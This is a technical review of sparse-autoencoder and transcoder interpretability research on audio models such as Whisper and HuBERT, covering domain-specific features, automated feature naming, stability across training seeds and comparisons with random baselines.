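The researchers used thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04 for frames, and 0.5 and 0.3 for clips. A feature that passes a higher threshold is a clearer specialist. They compared all three domains together and then each pair separately, so one feature can belong to two domains. Three invented features show how this works at the clip level with a threshold of 0.3:

| Feature | Speech | Sounds | Music | Domain |
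|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phoneme "m" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Speech |
| Steady tones | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Sounds and music |
| Sirens | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | None |

The feature for steady tones fails the three-way comparison because its value for music is only 0.2 higher than its value for sounds. In the pairwise comparisons, it counts as a feature of both music and sounds, because its values for them are 0.6 and 0.4 higher than its value for speech. Aparin and colleagues counted only features that belonged to a single domain when they compared layers.

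### Why so few features belong to environmental sounds alone

By this count, HuBERT had almost no features for environmental sounds alone, and Whisper had only a few, mainly at the frame level. In most layers of both models, nearly every feature assigned to sounds was also assigned to music, while the speech features formed a separate group. Aparin and colleagues suggest that many sound features are active more often in music than in the sound recordings. This is plausible, since a drum can sound like a knock and a held note like a hum.

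The test can detect features for properties that many environmental sounds share, but it misses features for one particular sound. In a collection with 50 equally common sounds, a perfect siren detector would be active in only 2% of the clips, so it could not reach a threshold of 0.3 even if it never responded to speech or music. Sadov's keyboard feature would probably fail for the same reason.

Many phoneme features have a similar problem at the frame level. "M" makes up roughly 3% of the sounds in English speech, so a feature that responds only to "m" would usually fall below even the lowest frame threshold, 0.04. It could easily pass at the clip level, because most sentences contain an "m".

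The dictionary's training mixture may have further reduced the number of features for environmental sound, because it contained three times as much music. If 200 kinds of environmental sound shared their 15% of the training frames equally, each would account for only 0.075% of the frames, so a feature for one of them would hardly reduce the average error.

### How the domains change from layer to layer

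In Whisper small, music features made up about 20–28% of the total at the clip level, peaking around layer 5 of 12. Speech features peaked at about 13% in the middle layers, then fell sharply between layers 6 and 7, to a few percent. At the frame level, however, speech features rose from about 2% at layer 6 to 3.5% at layer 7.

Aparin and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards representing speech more locally. But the frame-level rise is too small to account for the whole change. If the percentages refer to the full dictionary of 6,144 features, the number of speech specialists fell by roughly 600 for clips and rose by only about 90 for frames, so most of the features that stopped counting as specialists for clips did not become specialists for frames.

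Some of the clip-level drop could come from rare activations outside speech. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of speech frames and 0.2% of music frames. The difference of 0.098 passes the lowest frame threshold. In a 30-second music clip, the probability that the feature is active at least once is:

1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ = 95%

The feature would be active in almost every clip of both speech and music, so it would not count as a speech feature at the clip level. This calculation treats frames as independent. Real activations come in runs, which makes the feature less likely to be active in a given clip but does not remove the effect. Weak, occasional responses to music at layer 7 could remove many features from the clip-level count, even if they still responded mainly to speech.

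Clip length matters for the same reason. A feature active on the same 0.2% of frames would activate in only 39% of five-second clips. If the music clips were longer than the sound clips, some features could appear specific to music just because they had more chances to activate. Aparin and colleagues do not mention matching the lengths.

HuBERT had more speech features than Whisper at the clip level and fewer at the frame level. Aparin and colleagues interpret this to mean that HuBERT is more sensitive to properties of a whole recording, while Whisper has more features for local detail. In layers 6 and 7 of Whisper, music features activated more strongly than speech and sound features, with average non-zero activations of about 3 to 6 compared with 0.5 to 2. In HuBERT, the averages for all three domains were similar, between about 0.4 and 1.

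The SAEs for both models were trained on the same mixture of recordings, so the mixture alone cannot explain these differences. The models' own training is a more likely cause. HuBERT BASE was trained only on audiobooks, whereas Whisper was trained on internet audio, much of which probably had music in the background.

### Silence and the edges of speech

Some features mark where speech starts or stops. In a dictionary for block 16 of Whisper large-v3, Sadov found three features related to the beginning of a recording or of speech:

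| Feature | When it is active |
|---|---|
| 36618 | During silence before speech |
| 87 | At the start of speech after a period of silence |
| 16226 | During noise at the start of a recording |

Silence before speech sounds the same as silence after it, so feature 36618 needs information from outside the silent frame to distinguish them. Attention could supply this information from later frames. But Sadov trained this dictionary on audiobooks, in which the silence before the first word usually comes at the start of the recording, so the feature might respond to silence combined with an early position, which Whisper's position code makes available. An entirely silent recording would help separate these explanations, because if the feature is active in the first frames, it does not depend on later speech.

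Other features respond to boundaries within speech. Feature 7744 in the same dictionary, like the neuron in Whisper tiny described earlier, is active in gaps between words where a transcript would have a comma. In Sadov's 200-feature dictionary for Whisper tiny, feature 17 is active at the boundary between words even when no silence separates them.

Aparin and colleagues found a feature in layer 11 of HuBERT that marks the beginning of speech (3249) and another that marks the end (3081). They started with the features that activated most often in speech relative to music and other sounds. They then averaged the spectrograms around each feature's strongest activations and looked for energy mainly after the active frame, which indicates a beginning, or mainly before it, which indicates an end. Similar features appeared in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper.

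The researchers selected these features because they were much more active in speech, so the features are unlikely to respond to every sudden sound. It is less clear whether they mark the edges of words or of longer stretches of speech, since the paper describes them both ways. Counting activations in a sentence spoken without pauses would settle this, because a feature for the beginning of speech should activate once, while a feature for the beginning of words should activate several times.

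*ClusterVAD*, by El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss (2026), provides independent evidence that HuBERT separates speech from pauses. They sorted frames from layer 10 of HuBERT large into 100 clusters, using 1.8 hours of audiobooks read by one person. They labelled the clusters as speech or non-speech with an acoustic measure that is high for vowels and voiced consonants, so they needed no transcripts or hand-marked pauses. For a new recording, they compared each frame with the clusters to estimate the probability that it contained speech.

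They then used labelled recordings to choose the probability above which a frame counted as speech. On recordings of English meetings, with reference labels that marked every pause of at least 0.2 seconds, the method had a detection error of 8.8%, compared with 10.6% for the best of four detectors trained on labelled speech. When the reference labels counted pauses within a speaker's turn as speech, HuBERT's clusters did worse than the best trained detector (9.3% against 6.2%), partly because the method still detected those pauses.

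## Naming features from the sounds that activate them

Listening to the sounds that activate each feature in a dictionary of 6,144 would take a very long time, and searching by label finds only sounds that somebody has already labelled. For language models, researchers often automate this work by having a second model read the passages where a feature is active and describe what they share. With audio, the second model has to recognise the sounds before it can describe them. Paek and colleagues argued in 2025 that audio models could not yet characterise SAE features as reliably as language models do for text.

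A single frame also contains too little sound to name. A text token is usually a readable piece of a word, whereas a 20-millisecond frame of speech is only a fraction of a phoneme. A longer clip is easier to recognise, but one second of speech may contain a dozen phonemes, and the explaining model may describe other sounds in the clip instead of the one that activated the feature.

### Splicing active frames together

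Aparin and colleagues named features of Whisper small and HuBERT BASE in four steps:

1. Take the recordings that activate a feature most strongly and keep only the frames where its value exceeds 0.1.
2. Join these frames and cut the result into two-second pieces.
3. Use an audio captioning model to describe each piece.
4. Use GPT-4o mini, a language model, to merge the descriptions into one name.

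This produced names such as "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", which were not among the recordings' existing labels. It worked less well for speech. A feature active on the sound "ba" was named "a man is speaking", which fits the recordings but would also fit thousands of other features.

The splicing probably contributes to this problem. A two-second piece contains 100 frames, so an alarm that rings for two seconds can fill it without a cut. If the "ba" feature is active for four frames at a time, the piece consists of 25 fragments from different words, with a join every 80 milliseconds. Aparin and colleagues explain that the pieces for a feature that detects the vowel "A" contain various people uttering the isolated sound, which the captioner may mistake for a conversation. The captioner was also trained mainly on music and everyday sounds,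 so it might have missed the phoneme even in an intact recording. Captioning the same moments with and without splicing would separate the two causes.

Splicing also removes context that some features depend on. For Sadov's feature that is active in the silence before speech, the captioner would receive only silence. For a feature that responds to vowels after "m", it would receive the vowels without the "m".

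Aparin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 by trial. It gives weak activations as much influence as strong ones, and is especially low for Whisper's strongly activating music features. The test recordings were mostly speech, and the researchers suspect that small but frequent activations during speech biased many names towards speech.

Suppose the recordings contain one minute of sirens and 90 minutes of speech, and a feature has a value of 5 throughout the sirens and 0.2 in 2% of the speech. The speech supplies 108 seconds of active frames and the sirens 60, so 64% of the spliced audio is speech. If each frame counted in proportion to its activation, sirens would make up 93%. Using only the most strongly activating recordings should reduce the influence of weak activations. Speech-related names were still the most common for both models, although many of those features may really respond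 to speech.

### Describing neurons in sound classifiers

An earlier method captioned whole clips, which avoids splicing. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND* (short for Audio Network Dissection), named neurons in AST and in two versions of BEATs. They had fine-tuned one version of BEATs on the everyday sounds of ESC-50, and had frozen the other except for its final layer. Their method works as follows:

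1. SALMONN, an audio-language model, writes a caption for each clip in ESC-50.
2. For each neuron, the language model Llama 2 summarises what the captions of the five most activating clips have in common. It does the same for the five least activating clips.
3. The software deletes any point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second. If both mention "no background noise", for example, that point disappears.
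4. The software extracts words related to sound from what remains and uses them as the neuron's names.

The researchers also tried choosing a name from a fixed list. For each candidate, they measured how similar its text is to every clip's caption, then compared this row of numbers with the neuron's activations on the same clips. An invented example with three clips shows the calculation, using cosine similarity for the last column:

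| | Dog clip | Rain clip | Siren clip | Match with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Caption's similarity to "siren" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Caption's similarity to "rain" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

This comparison uses every clip, including those where the neuron is inactive, so it depends less on the top examples than the summaries do.

Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for one class, so its correct name is known. Wu and colleagues used these neurons to compare the caption method with a version that uses CLAP to match the audio directly to the names.

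| Model | Classifier's own accuracy | Correct names, captions | Correct names, CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.0% | 100% | 96% |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | 89.75% | 76% | 74% |
| BEATs, frozen | 84.75% | 58% | 46% |

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers tried five ways of comparing the rows and reported the best result in each case. On AST, the accuracy of the caption method ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the comparison used. Nobody knows the correct names for neurons in the middle of a network, so researchers cannot check which comparison works best for them.

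Wu and colleagues themselves rated the descriptions of 120 neurons in AST, after a trial with crowd workers gave poor results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the summaries averaged 3.49, and the names that the caption method chose from a list averaged 3.24. The list for this test was much larger and contained some odd phrases. One neuron's top clips were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two recordings of clapping. The caption method named it "bell-ringers crucifying", and the CLAP method chose "steam rushing". The neuron's summary mentioned a croaking frog, probably because SALMONN misidentified the creaking door.

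Even accurate words can be too general. "Loud" was among the names of 22,612 of AST's 55,346 neurons, or 41%. The top clips for these neurons did tend to be louder, but a word that applies to so many neurons does little to distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the names could guide the removal of a concept. For each of the 50 classes, they removed the neurons that had the class among their names and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. For AST, the averages were:

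| How they chose the neurons | Neurons removed | Fall for the named class | Fall for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from summaries | 2,808 | 10.73 | 6.83 |
| Names from a list, caption method | 3,317 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| At random | 3,000 | 13.52 | 13.48 |

Removing neurons named from summaries hurt the named class more than other classes, though it also did considerable damage to the others. Removing neurons named from the list had no such selective effect, although the same method had named every output neuron in AST correctly. A method's success in the output layer is therefore weak evidence that it works elsewhere in the network. The summary names were more selective in the fine-tuned BEATs (a fall of 2.00 against 0.51), but the difference almost vanished in the frozen version (0.65 against 0.55).

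### Choosing representative clips

In *AR&D* (Audio Retrieve and Describe), Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) extended automatic naming to SAE features in Qwen2-Audio. They trained the SAEs on layers 5, 16 and 26 of its language model, not on the Whisper encoder that processes the audio. The names therefore describe what the language model represents, which may differ from what the encoder represents.

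For each feature, the researchers first scored about 118,000 clips:

representativeness = average activation × share of positions where the feature is active

The score favours clips in which a feature is active for a long time. Suppose a clip has ten positions. A feature with a value of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere has an average of 1 and is active in 10% of positions, which gives a score of 0.1. A feature with a value of 1 throughout has the same average but a score of 1. Favouring long activation suits features for a hum or an emotional tone of voice, but for a phoneme feature, a clip with weak activation throughout could rank above a clear example of the phoneme.

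Faisal and colleagues took the four highest-scoring and four lowest-scoring clips for each feature and represented each clip as a CLAP vector. They then calculated a monosemanticity score:

m = (E_high − E_low) / √((σ_high² + σ_low²) / 2)

E_high is the average similarity between pairs of the highest-scoring clips, and σ_high is the standard deviation of those similarities. E_low and σ_low are the same measures for the lowest-scoring clips. A feature has a high m when its highest-scoring clips resemble one another much more than its lowest-scoring clips do. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.10, m is about 7.6.

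The researchers kept the 5,000 features with the highest scores. An audio-language model, SeaLLM-Audio, captioned each feature's four top clips, and Llama 3 named the concept that the captions shared.

The monosemanticity score has several weaknesses:

- Four clips form only six pairs, so the standard deviations are rough estimates, and an accidentally small one can produce a very high score.
- Many features are probably inactive in most clips, so their four "lowest" clips are an arbitrary selection from thousands of ties.
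- The score depends on what CLAP considers similar. Two speakers saying the same phoneme in different surroundings could have quite different CLAP vectors.

In layer 26, the best SAE feature scored 9.33, compared with 1.14 for the best of the model's original coordinates. The SAE dictionary is larger, so it had more chances to produce an extreme value. The scores for layers 5 and 16 are uncertain because the paper gives 9.17 and 9.31 in its main results but no more than 7.06 and 7.89 in a later comparison.

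Faisal and colleagues also compared the names with the labels in FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds. They counted a name and a label as a match if their CLAP similarity exceeded 0.7.

| Method, layer 26 | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full representativeness score | 0.60 |
| Share of active positions only | 0.45 |
| Average activation only | 0.42 |
| Random clips | 0.15 |
| Original coordinates instead of SAE features | 0.08 |

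Combining strength and duration produced clearly better matches than either alone. The paper does not specify whether names and labels were matched clip by clip or as two complete lists. Only a clip-by-clip comparison would show whether a feature called "siren" is active when a siren sounds.

Experts rated the names of 50 random concepts 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for the original coordinates. But they listened to the most representative clips, the same clips the names came from, so the ratings measure how well the names fit those clips and don't test whether the names predict when the features will be active.

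As a further check, the researchers set features related to emotion or gender to chosen values and counted how often Qwen2-Audio's answer changed to the intended category. The answer changed for 75% of recordings steered from neutral to happy, 68% from sad to happy, 47% from happy to angry and 61% from female to male. When they used the original coordinates instead, the figures were between 4% and 13%. The features evidently influence the answers, though perhaps only by making words such as "happy" more likely.

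### Predicting activations on new audio

In a stricter test, a person or a model receives only a feature's name and a set of clips that weren't used to choose the name, then predicts which clips activate the feature. If half of them do, random guessing is 50% accurate on average.

How well a name separates active from inactive clips depends on which inactive clips are chosen. Suppose the ten active clips contain a man saying "ba" and the ten inactive clips contain music. The name "a man is speaking" would identify the active clips perfectly. If the inactive clips instead contained men saying other syllables, the same name would do no better than chance. A stricter test would use the name to predict the activation at every frame and compare the predictions with the real values. This would also detect names that describe the clip correctly but not the frames where the feature activates.

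*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to a speech generator, CosyVoice3, with a stronger explaining model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. CosyVoice3 processes text and speech in one sequence, which allowed a comparison of how text and audio features are named within the same model. Gemini named each feature from its five strongest activations, given as marked text or as one-second clips centred on the active moment. It then rated how well the name fitted lower-ranked examples of the same feature and examples of other features.

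The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a real example of a feature receives a higher rating than an example of another feature, so chance is 0.5. In layer 20, AUROC was 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for audio features and 0.56 for features active on both. Part of the gap may arise because many text features respond to a single word, such as "British", which makes them easier to describe.

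The audio names nevertheless included phonetic details such as the consonant "k" and the sequence "ing", which the AudioSAE captioner tended to miss. The stronger model and the intact clips could both have helped. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that their test is circular, because the same model wrote and scored the names. If Gemini consistently misidentified a sound, it could give a high score to a wrong name. The test examples also came from each feature's 20 strongest activations, so the scores do not measure how well the names fit weaker ones.

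*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* adds a check with human listeners. The researchers gave Gemini 3.5 Flash five clips that activated a feature in the speech generator Qwen3-TTS and five that did not, and asked it to name what distinguished them. Gemini then used that name to sort 20 new clips. Across 500 random SAE features, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% when given another feature's name.

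A name passed if Gemini sorted at least 75% of the new clips correctly and the feature met two consistency requirements. Names passed for 684 of the 3,583 features (19%). Human listeners applied a sample of these names correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 51.0% for names that had failed. The automatic tests therefore select better names, but people could not apply even those very reliably. Some names may have passed partly by luck, and others may refer to differences that are hard for people to hear.

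Of the first 92 features that passed, 72 were named for a type of voice, such as a male narrator or a breathy storyteller. Clip length may help explain why these names differ so much from the phonemes that Koriagin and colleagues found. Gemini was given clips of up to 20 seconds, in which a voice is present throughout but a single phoneme is easy to miss. The studies also used different speech generators and versions of Gemini. Giving one explaining model both one-second and 20-second clips for the same features would show how much the names depend on clip length.

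## Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

If people can use a feature's name to predict which new clips activate it, the feature probably responds to one kind of sound. Papers on SAEs often cite other evidence that features are meaningful, such as accurate reconstructions or features that reappear when researchers repeat the training. These are measures of different things, and a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

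### Four properties

Accurate reconstruction is a property of the whole dictionary. The usual measure is explained variance, or R²:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and m is the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1, and one that always outputs m scores 0.

Stability, selectivity and influence are properties of single features:

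| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the feature reappear in a new training run? | Train a second SAE from a different random start and look for a match |
| Selectivity | Does it respond to one class of sound? | F1 = 2 × (active frames in the class) / (active frames + frames in the class) |
| Influence | Does the model's output depend on it? | loss(x̂ − f_j d_j) − loss(x̂) |

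In the last row, f_j is the feature's activation, d_j is its direction, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct transcript. The difference is how much worse the prediction becomes without the feature.

A feature that tracks loudness could appear in every training run and strongly influence the transcript, yet have a low F1 for every phoneme. A perfect sneeze detector would have an F1 of 1 for sneezes, but removing it might not change any words in the transcript. Removing it would also barely change R², because sneezes are rare.

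Researchers can also test a feature's influence by partly suppressing it instead of setting it to zero. In language models, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that partial suppression gave more precise control over single concepts when applied to SAE features than when applied to the original activations.

### Matching features by when they are active

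Two SAEs trained from different random starts number their features differently, so researchers need a rule for deciding which ones correspond. Aparin and colleagues compare the frames in which two features are active, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (frames where both are active) / (frames where at least one is active)

Two features match if their IoU is above 0.5. Suppose one is active in 100 frames, the other in 90, and both in 70. At least one is active in 120 frames, so the IoU is 70/120 = 0.58 and they match. If they were both active in only 60 frames, the IoU would be 60/130 = 0.46 and they would not match.

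The rule is sensitive to small differences in timing. If two features are each active for four frames at a time and one starts a frame later, they share three frames out of five, for an IoU of 0.6. A delay of two frames, or 40 milliseconds, lowers the IoU to 0.33. Splitting a feature can also prevent a match. If one SAE has a single "m" feature and the other divides the same frames equally between two features, each of the two has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the single feature, so neither matches.

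Unrelated features seldom match by chance. If two features are each active in a share p of frames, independently of each other, their expected IoU is p / (2 − p). The average feature in these dictionaries is active in 0.8% of frames, which gives an expected IoU of 0.4%. But about two-thirds of the LibriSpeech frames in this comparison were probably padding, and two features that were active throughout the padding would match almost regardless of when they were active during speech.

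### How many features reappear

Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs for HuBERT with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. They also compared the finished SAEs for both models with copies saved halfway through training. The percentages below are their counts divided by 6,144, the number of features in each dictionary.

| Layer | HuBERT, second seed, speech | HuBERT, second seed, sounds | HuBERT, second seed, music | HuBERT, halfway copy, speech | Whisper, halfway copy, speech |
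|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% | 25% | 21% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 41% | 32% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% | 59% | 26% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% | 82% | 61% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% | 71% | 76% |

The paper's abstract introduces SAEs for both Whisper and HuBERT, then reports that "over 50% of the features remain consistent across random seeds". On speech, this is true of HuBERT's layers 10 and 12, but the average over the five layers is 41%. On music, it is true only of layer 10, and on everyday sounds, it is not true of any layer. The paper doesn't report results from a second seed for Whisper.

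The halfway copy is an easier comparison because it comes from the same training run. In HuBERT, it matched more features than the second seed at every layer and on all three kinds of audio. If the same holds for Whisper, a second seed would match less than a third of the features in layers 1, 4 and 7 on speech. The halfway copy matched 76% at layer 12, so a second seed could match more than 50% there, but this result does not show that it would.

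Dead features lower all these percentages but don't explain the result for HuBERT's first layer. At least 1,672 of its features were live, because that many matched the halfway copy on music, so the 419 features that the second seed recovered on speech are at most 25% of the live ones.

The lower figures for sounds and music may partly reflect the smaller amount of audio. Aparin and colleagues used 500 recordings of each kind, but these contained 749,450 frames of speech, 74,700 of everyday sounds and 86,220 of music. In the smaller samples, more features will never activate, and others will be active in so few frames that one or two determine whether they match. Comparing equal numbers of unpadded frames would show whether features for music are less stable than features for speech.

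### Duplicates and the overlap between models

The same measure can reveal redundancy within a dictionary. Aparin and colleagues call a feature duplicated if its IoU with another feature of the same SAE is high. On speech, 0.4% to 5.7% of HuBERT's features had a duplicate, depending on the layer. For Whisper, the share was about 4% in layers 10 and 12 but 12% to 13% in layers 1, 4 and 7. On music, it reached 22% in Whisper's first layer. The paper's discussion covers only the final layers, where the share was below 5%, but its table includes the higher counts for Whisper's earlier layers. Still, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, a Google language model, had more redundancy, with duplicates for 17% to 48% of features.

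Duplicate features can inflate the stability figures. If one dictionary has ten near-copies of a feature and the other has one, all ten count as recovered. Pairing each feature with at most one partner would prevent this. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, uses a standard assignment algorithm to match features between SAEs.

HuBERT and Whisper had few features in common. On speech, between 0.8% (layer 1) and 2.9% (layer 12) of HuBERT's features matched one from the same layer of Whisper. On music, only six of the 6,144 features in layer 12 did. Aparin and colleagues think differences in the models' training data and objectives are the likely cause.

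HuBERT and Whisper share far fewer features than two HuBERT seeds do. In layer 12, the second HuBERT seed recovered 3,164 features and Whisper only 180. The models may still represent similar sounds, since features from both dictionaries covered about 90% of frames with the right phoneme label. Features could fail to match because one model represents a phoneme 40 milliseconds later than the other or divides it among more features. The test also compared only layers with the same number, although HuBERT's layer 7 might correspond better to Whisper's layer 10. Allowing a shift of a few frames and comparing all pairs of layers would make the test fairer.

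### Why training runs disagree

An unstable feature may still have a meaning. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature of a language-model SAE would reappear in an independent training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

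They also used synthetic data to show how SAEs can learn different features that occupy the same space. Vowels may be an example in speech. They differ mainly in how high and how far forward the tongue is, so their vectors might lie roughly in a plane. One SAE could divide the plane into high, low, front and back vowels, and another into high front, high back, low front and low back. Few of their features would match, although both SAEs described the same plane.

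If HuBERT behaves like these language models, the features not recovered with the second seed matter less than you would expect from their number. Removing all the unmatched features at once and measuring the fall in R² would test this.

Stability also depends on how researchers train the SAE. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. These figures are for the longest training run, one billion tokens, and shorter runs were generally less stable. The HuBERT percentages are for training on 500 million frames with an average of 50 active features, and other settings could give quite different results.

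The same paper describes a way to identify stable features from a single training run. Six statistics from that run distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance. Activation frequency alone gave only 0.610. Researchers could check such statistics on HuBERT's two seeds, then use them to estimate stability for Whisper, which has only one seed.

### Transcoders and the audit of seven encoders

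A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but a different target. It reads the activation x at one point in the model and predicts the activation y at a later point:

ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Training reduces ‖y − ŷ‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖². Often x is the input of an MLP and y its output. If the prediction ŷ is accurate and the features are interpretable, researchers can describe what the MLP computes, for example that it combines evidence of closed lips and voicing into evidence for "b".

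In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs and transcoders to seven frozen audio encoders. Their transcoders predicted the next layer's activations with an R² of up to 0.998. But in the encoder they call Whisper-S, presumably Whisper small, they found no "class-monosemantic routing", which appears to mean that no transcoder feature carried information about just one class of sound. Across all the layer transitions they examined, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was 0.123, so differences in explained variance account for only 1.5% of the variation in monosemanticity.

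An R² of 0.998 may overstate how much the transcoder has learned. Each transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, so most of the next layer's activation is already present in the current one. If a block's output has 1% of the variance of the stream, copying the current activation unchanged gives an R² of about 0.99. A transcoder that mostly copies would therefore score well without explaining what the block does. Comparing it with a plain copy, or predicting only what the block adds, would show how much it has learned.

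The finding of zero for Whisper-S depends on which classes were used. The ICML abstract does not list them or define the threshold for monosemanticity, but it mentions event classification, music and emotion in speech among the encoders' uses. If the classes were everyday sounds or emotions, a feature that perfectly detected the sound "m" would be active in several of them, so it would not count as monosemantic. The result is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee selective features, but weaker evidence that Whisper has no features with one meaning.

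CLAP-HTSAT, a version of CLAP, concentrated the evidence for each label in about eight SAE features on average. The speech encoders spread it over larger sets of more polysemantic features. This fits CLAP's training on written descriptions of sounds, which is much closer to labelling sounds than Whisper's training is.

Batra and colleagues also found that features can be unstable even when the activation vector is stable. When they corrupted the audio, Whisper-S's vectors kept pointing in roughly the same direction, but the SAE features that mattered to the classifier stopped activating, and the classifier's score fell more than it did with any other encoder. For example, suppose noise changes an activation from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.05). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.99, but a feature that activates only when the second number is above 0.1 switches off.

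Transcoders can also predict correctly by a method that the model does not use. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, gives an example in which the model simply replaces every number with its absolute value. The training data repeat one input, p, which has three ones followed by zeros. The transcoder learns a feature of this form:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature is 1 when x is p, because p·p = 3. It is 0 when the input has only one or two of p's three ones. So the transcoder memorises the answer for p, although the model treats p like any other input. Whisper's padding could cause the same problem, because it produces huge numbers of nearly identical frames.

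### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

A high score is evidence of learning only if an SAE that has learned less scores lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison in language models, mainly on layer 12 of a version of Gemma 2. They trained normal SAEs and three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to activate them.
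- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate the features stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and decoder directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

| Measure | Normal SAE | Closest baseline, as summarised in the paper | Fully frozen baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 and 0.60 |
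| Accuracy of predictions from feature names | 0.90 | 0.87 | Frozen encoder: about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Classification from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 and 0.65, where the normal SAE also scored 0.70 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 and 0.63 |

The fully frozen figures for classification come from SAEs with more active features, which is why the normal score differs.

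Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the reconstruction and editing scores closest to those of ordinary SAEs come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any target at right angles to that start. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 allows for a lot of learning. The fully frozen SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

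Classification from one feature is the measure that most clearly failed to separate normal SAEs from random directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will correlate with almost any broad category.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language-model features for predicting clinical trial outcomes, got a different result with a narrower test. It selected the best feature for each attribute on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The mean F1 was 0.399 for SAE features, 0.221 for random directions and 0.137 for neurons. When a classifier could combine many features to predict whether a trial would be completed, SAE features beat random directions by only 1.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. SAE features seem to have a clearer advantage when each has to identify a specific property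 alone.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE variants reached an R² of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a variant called Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

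Aparin and colleagues chose BatchTopK for AudioSAE because its reconstruction and sparsity were slightly better, but those measures did not predict recovery of the true features in this test. The synthetic task was harder in that it had 32 features per dimension, compared with eight in AudioSAE, but simpler in that its features were independent, whereas real sounds occur together. The percentages may therefore not carry over to audio, but a dictionary that misses rare features would be a particular problem for sounds such as sneezes.

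Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Random models and noisy measures

An SAE might also learn real patterns that come from the data instead of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The features received interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar scores in many settings, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

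In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter reports that other interpretability researchers consider this result valid but attribute part of it to the automatic naming method.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, addresses that weakness. Scores based on written explanations depend on the quality of the explanation as well as the interpretability of the feature, so the researchers adapted existing tests to work without explanations. This would be especially useful in audio, where the captioner in AudioSAE described a feature for "ba" as a man speaking. Listeners could instead hear four short clips that activate a feature and one that does not, and pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If all five clips contained men speaking, listeners could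 do better than that only by hearing the "ba", which they would not have to name.

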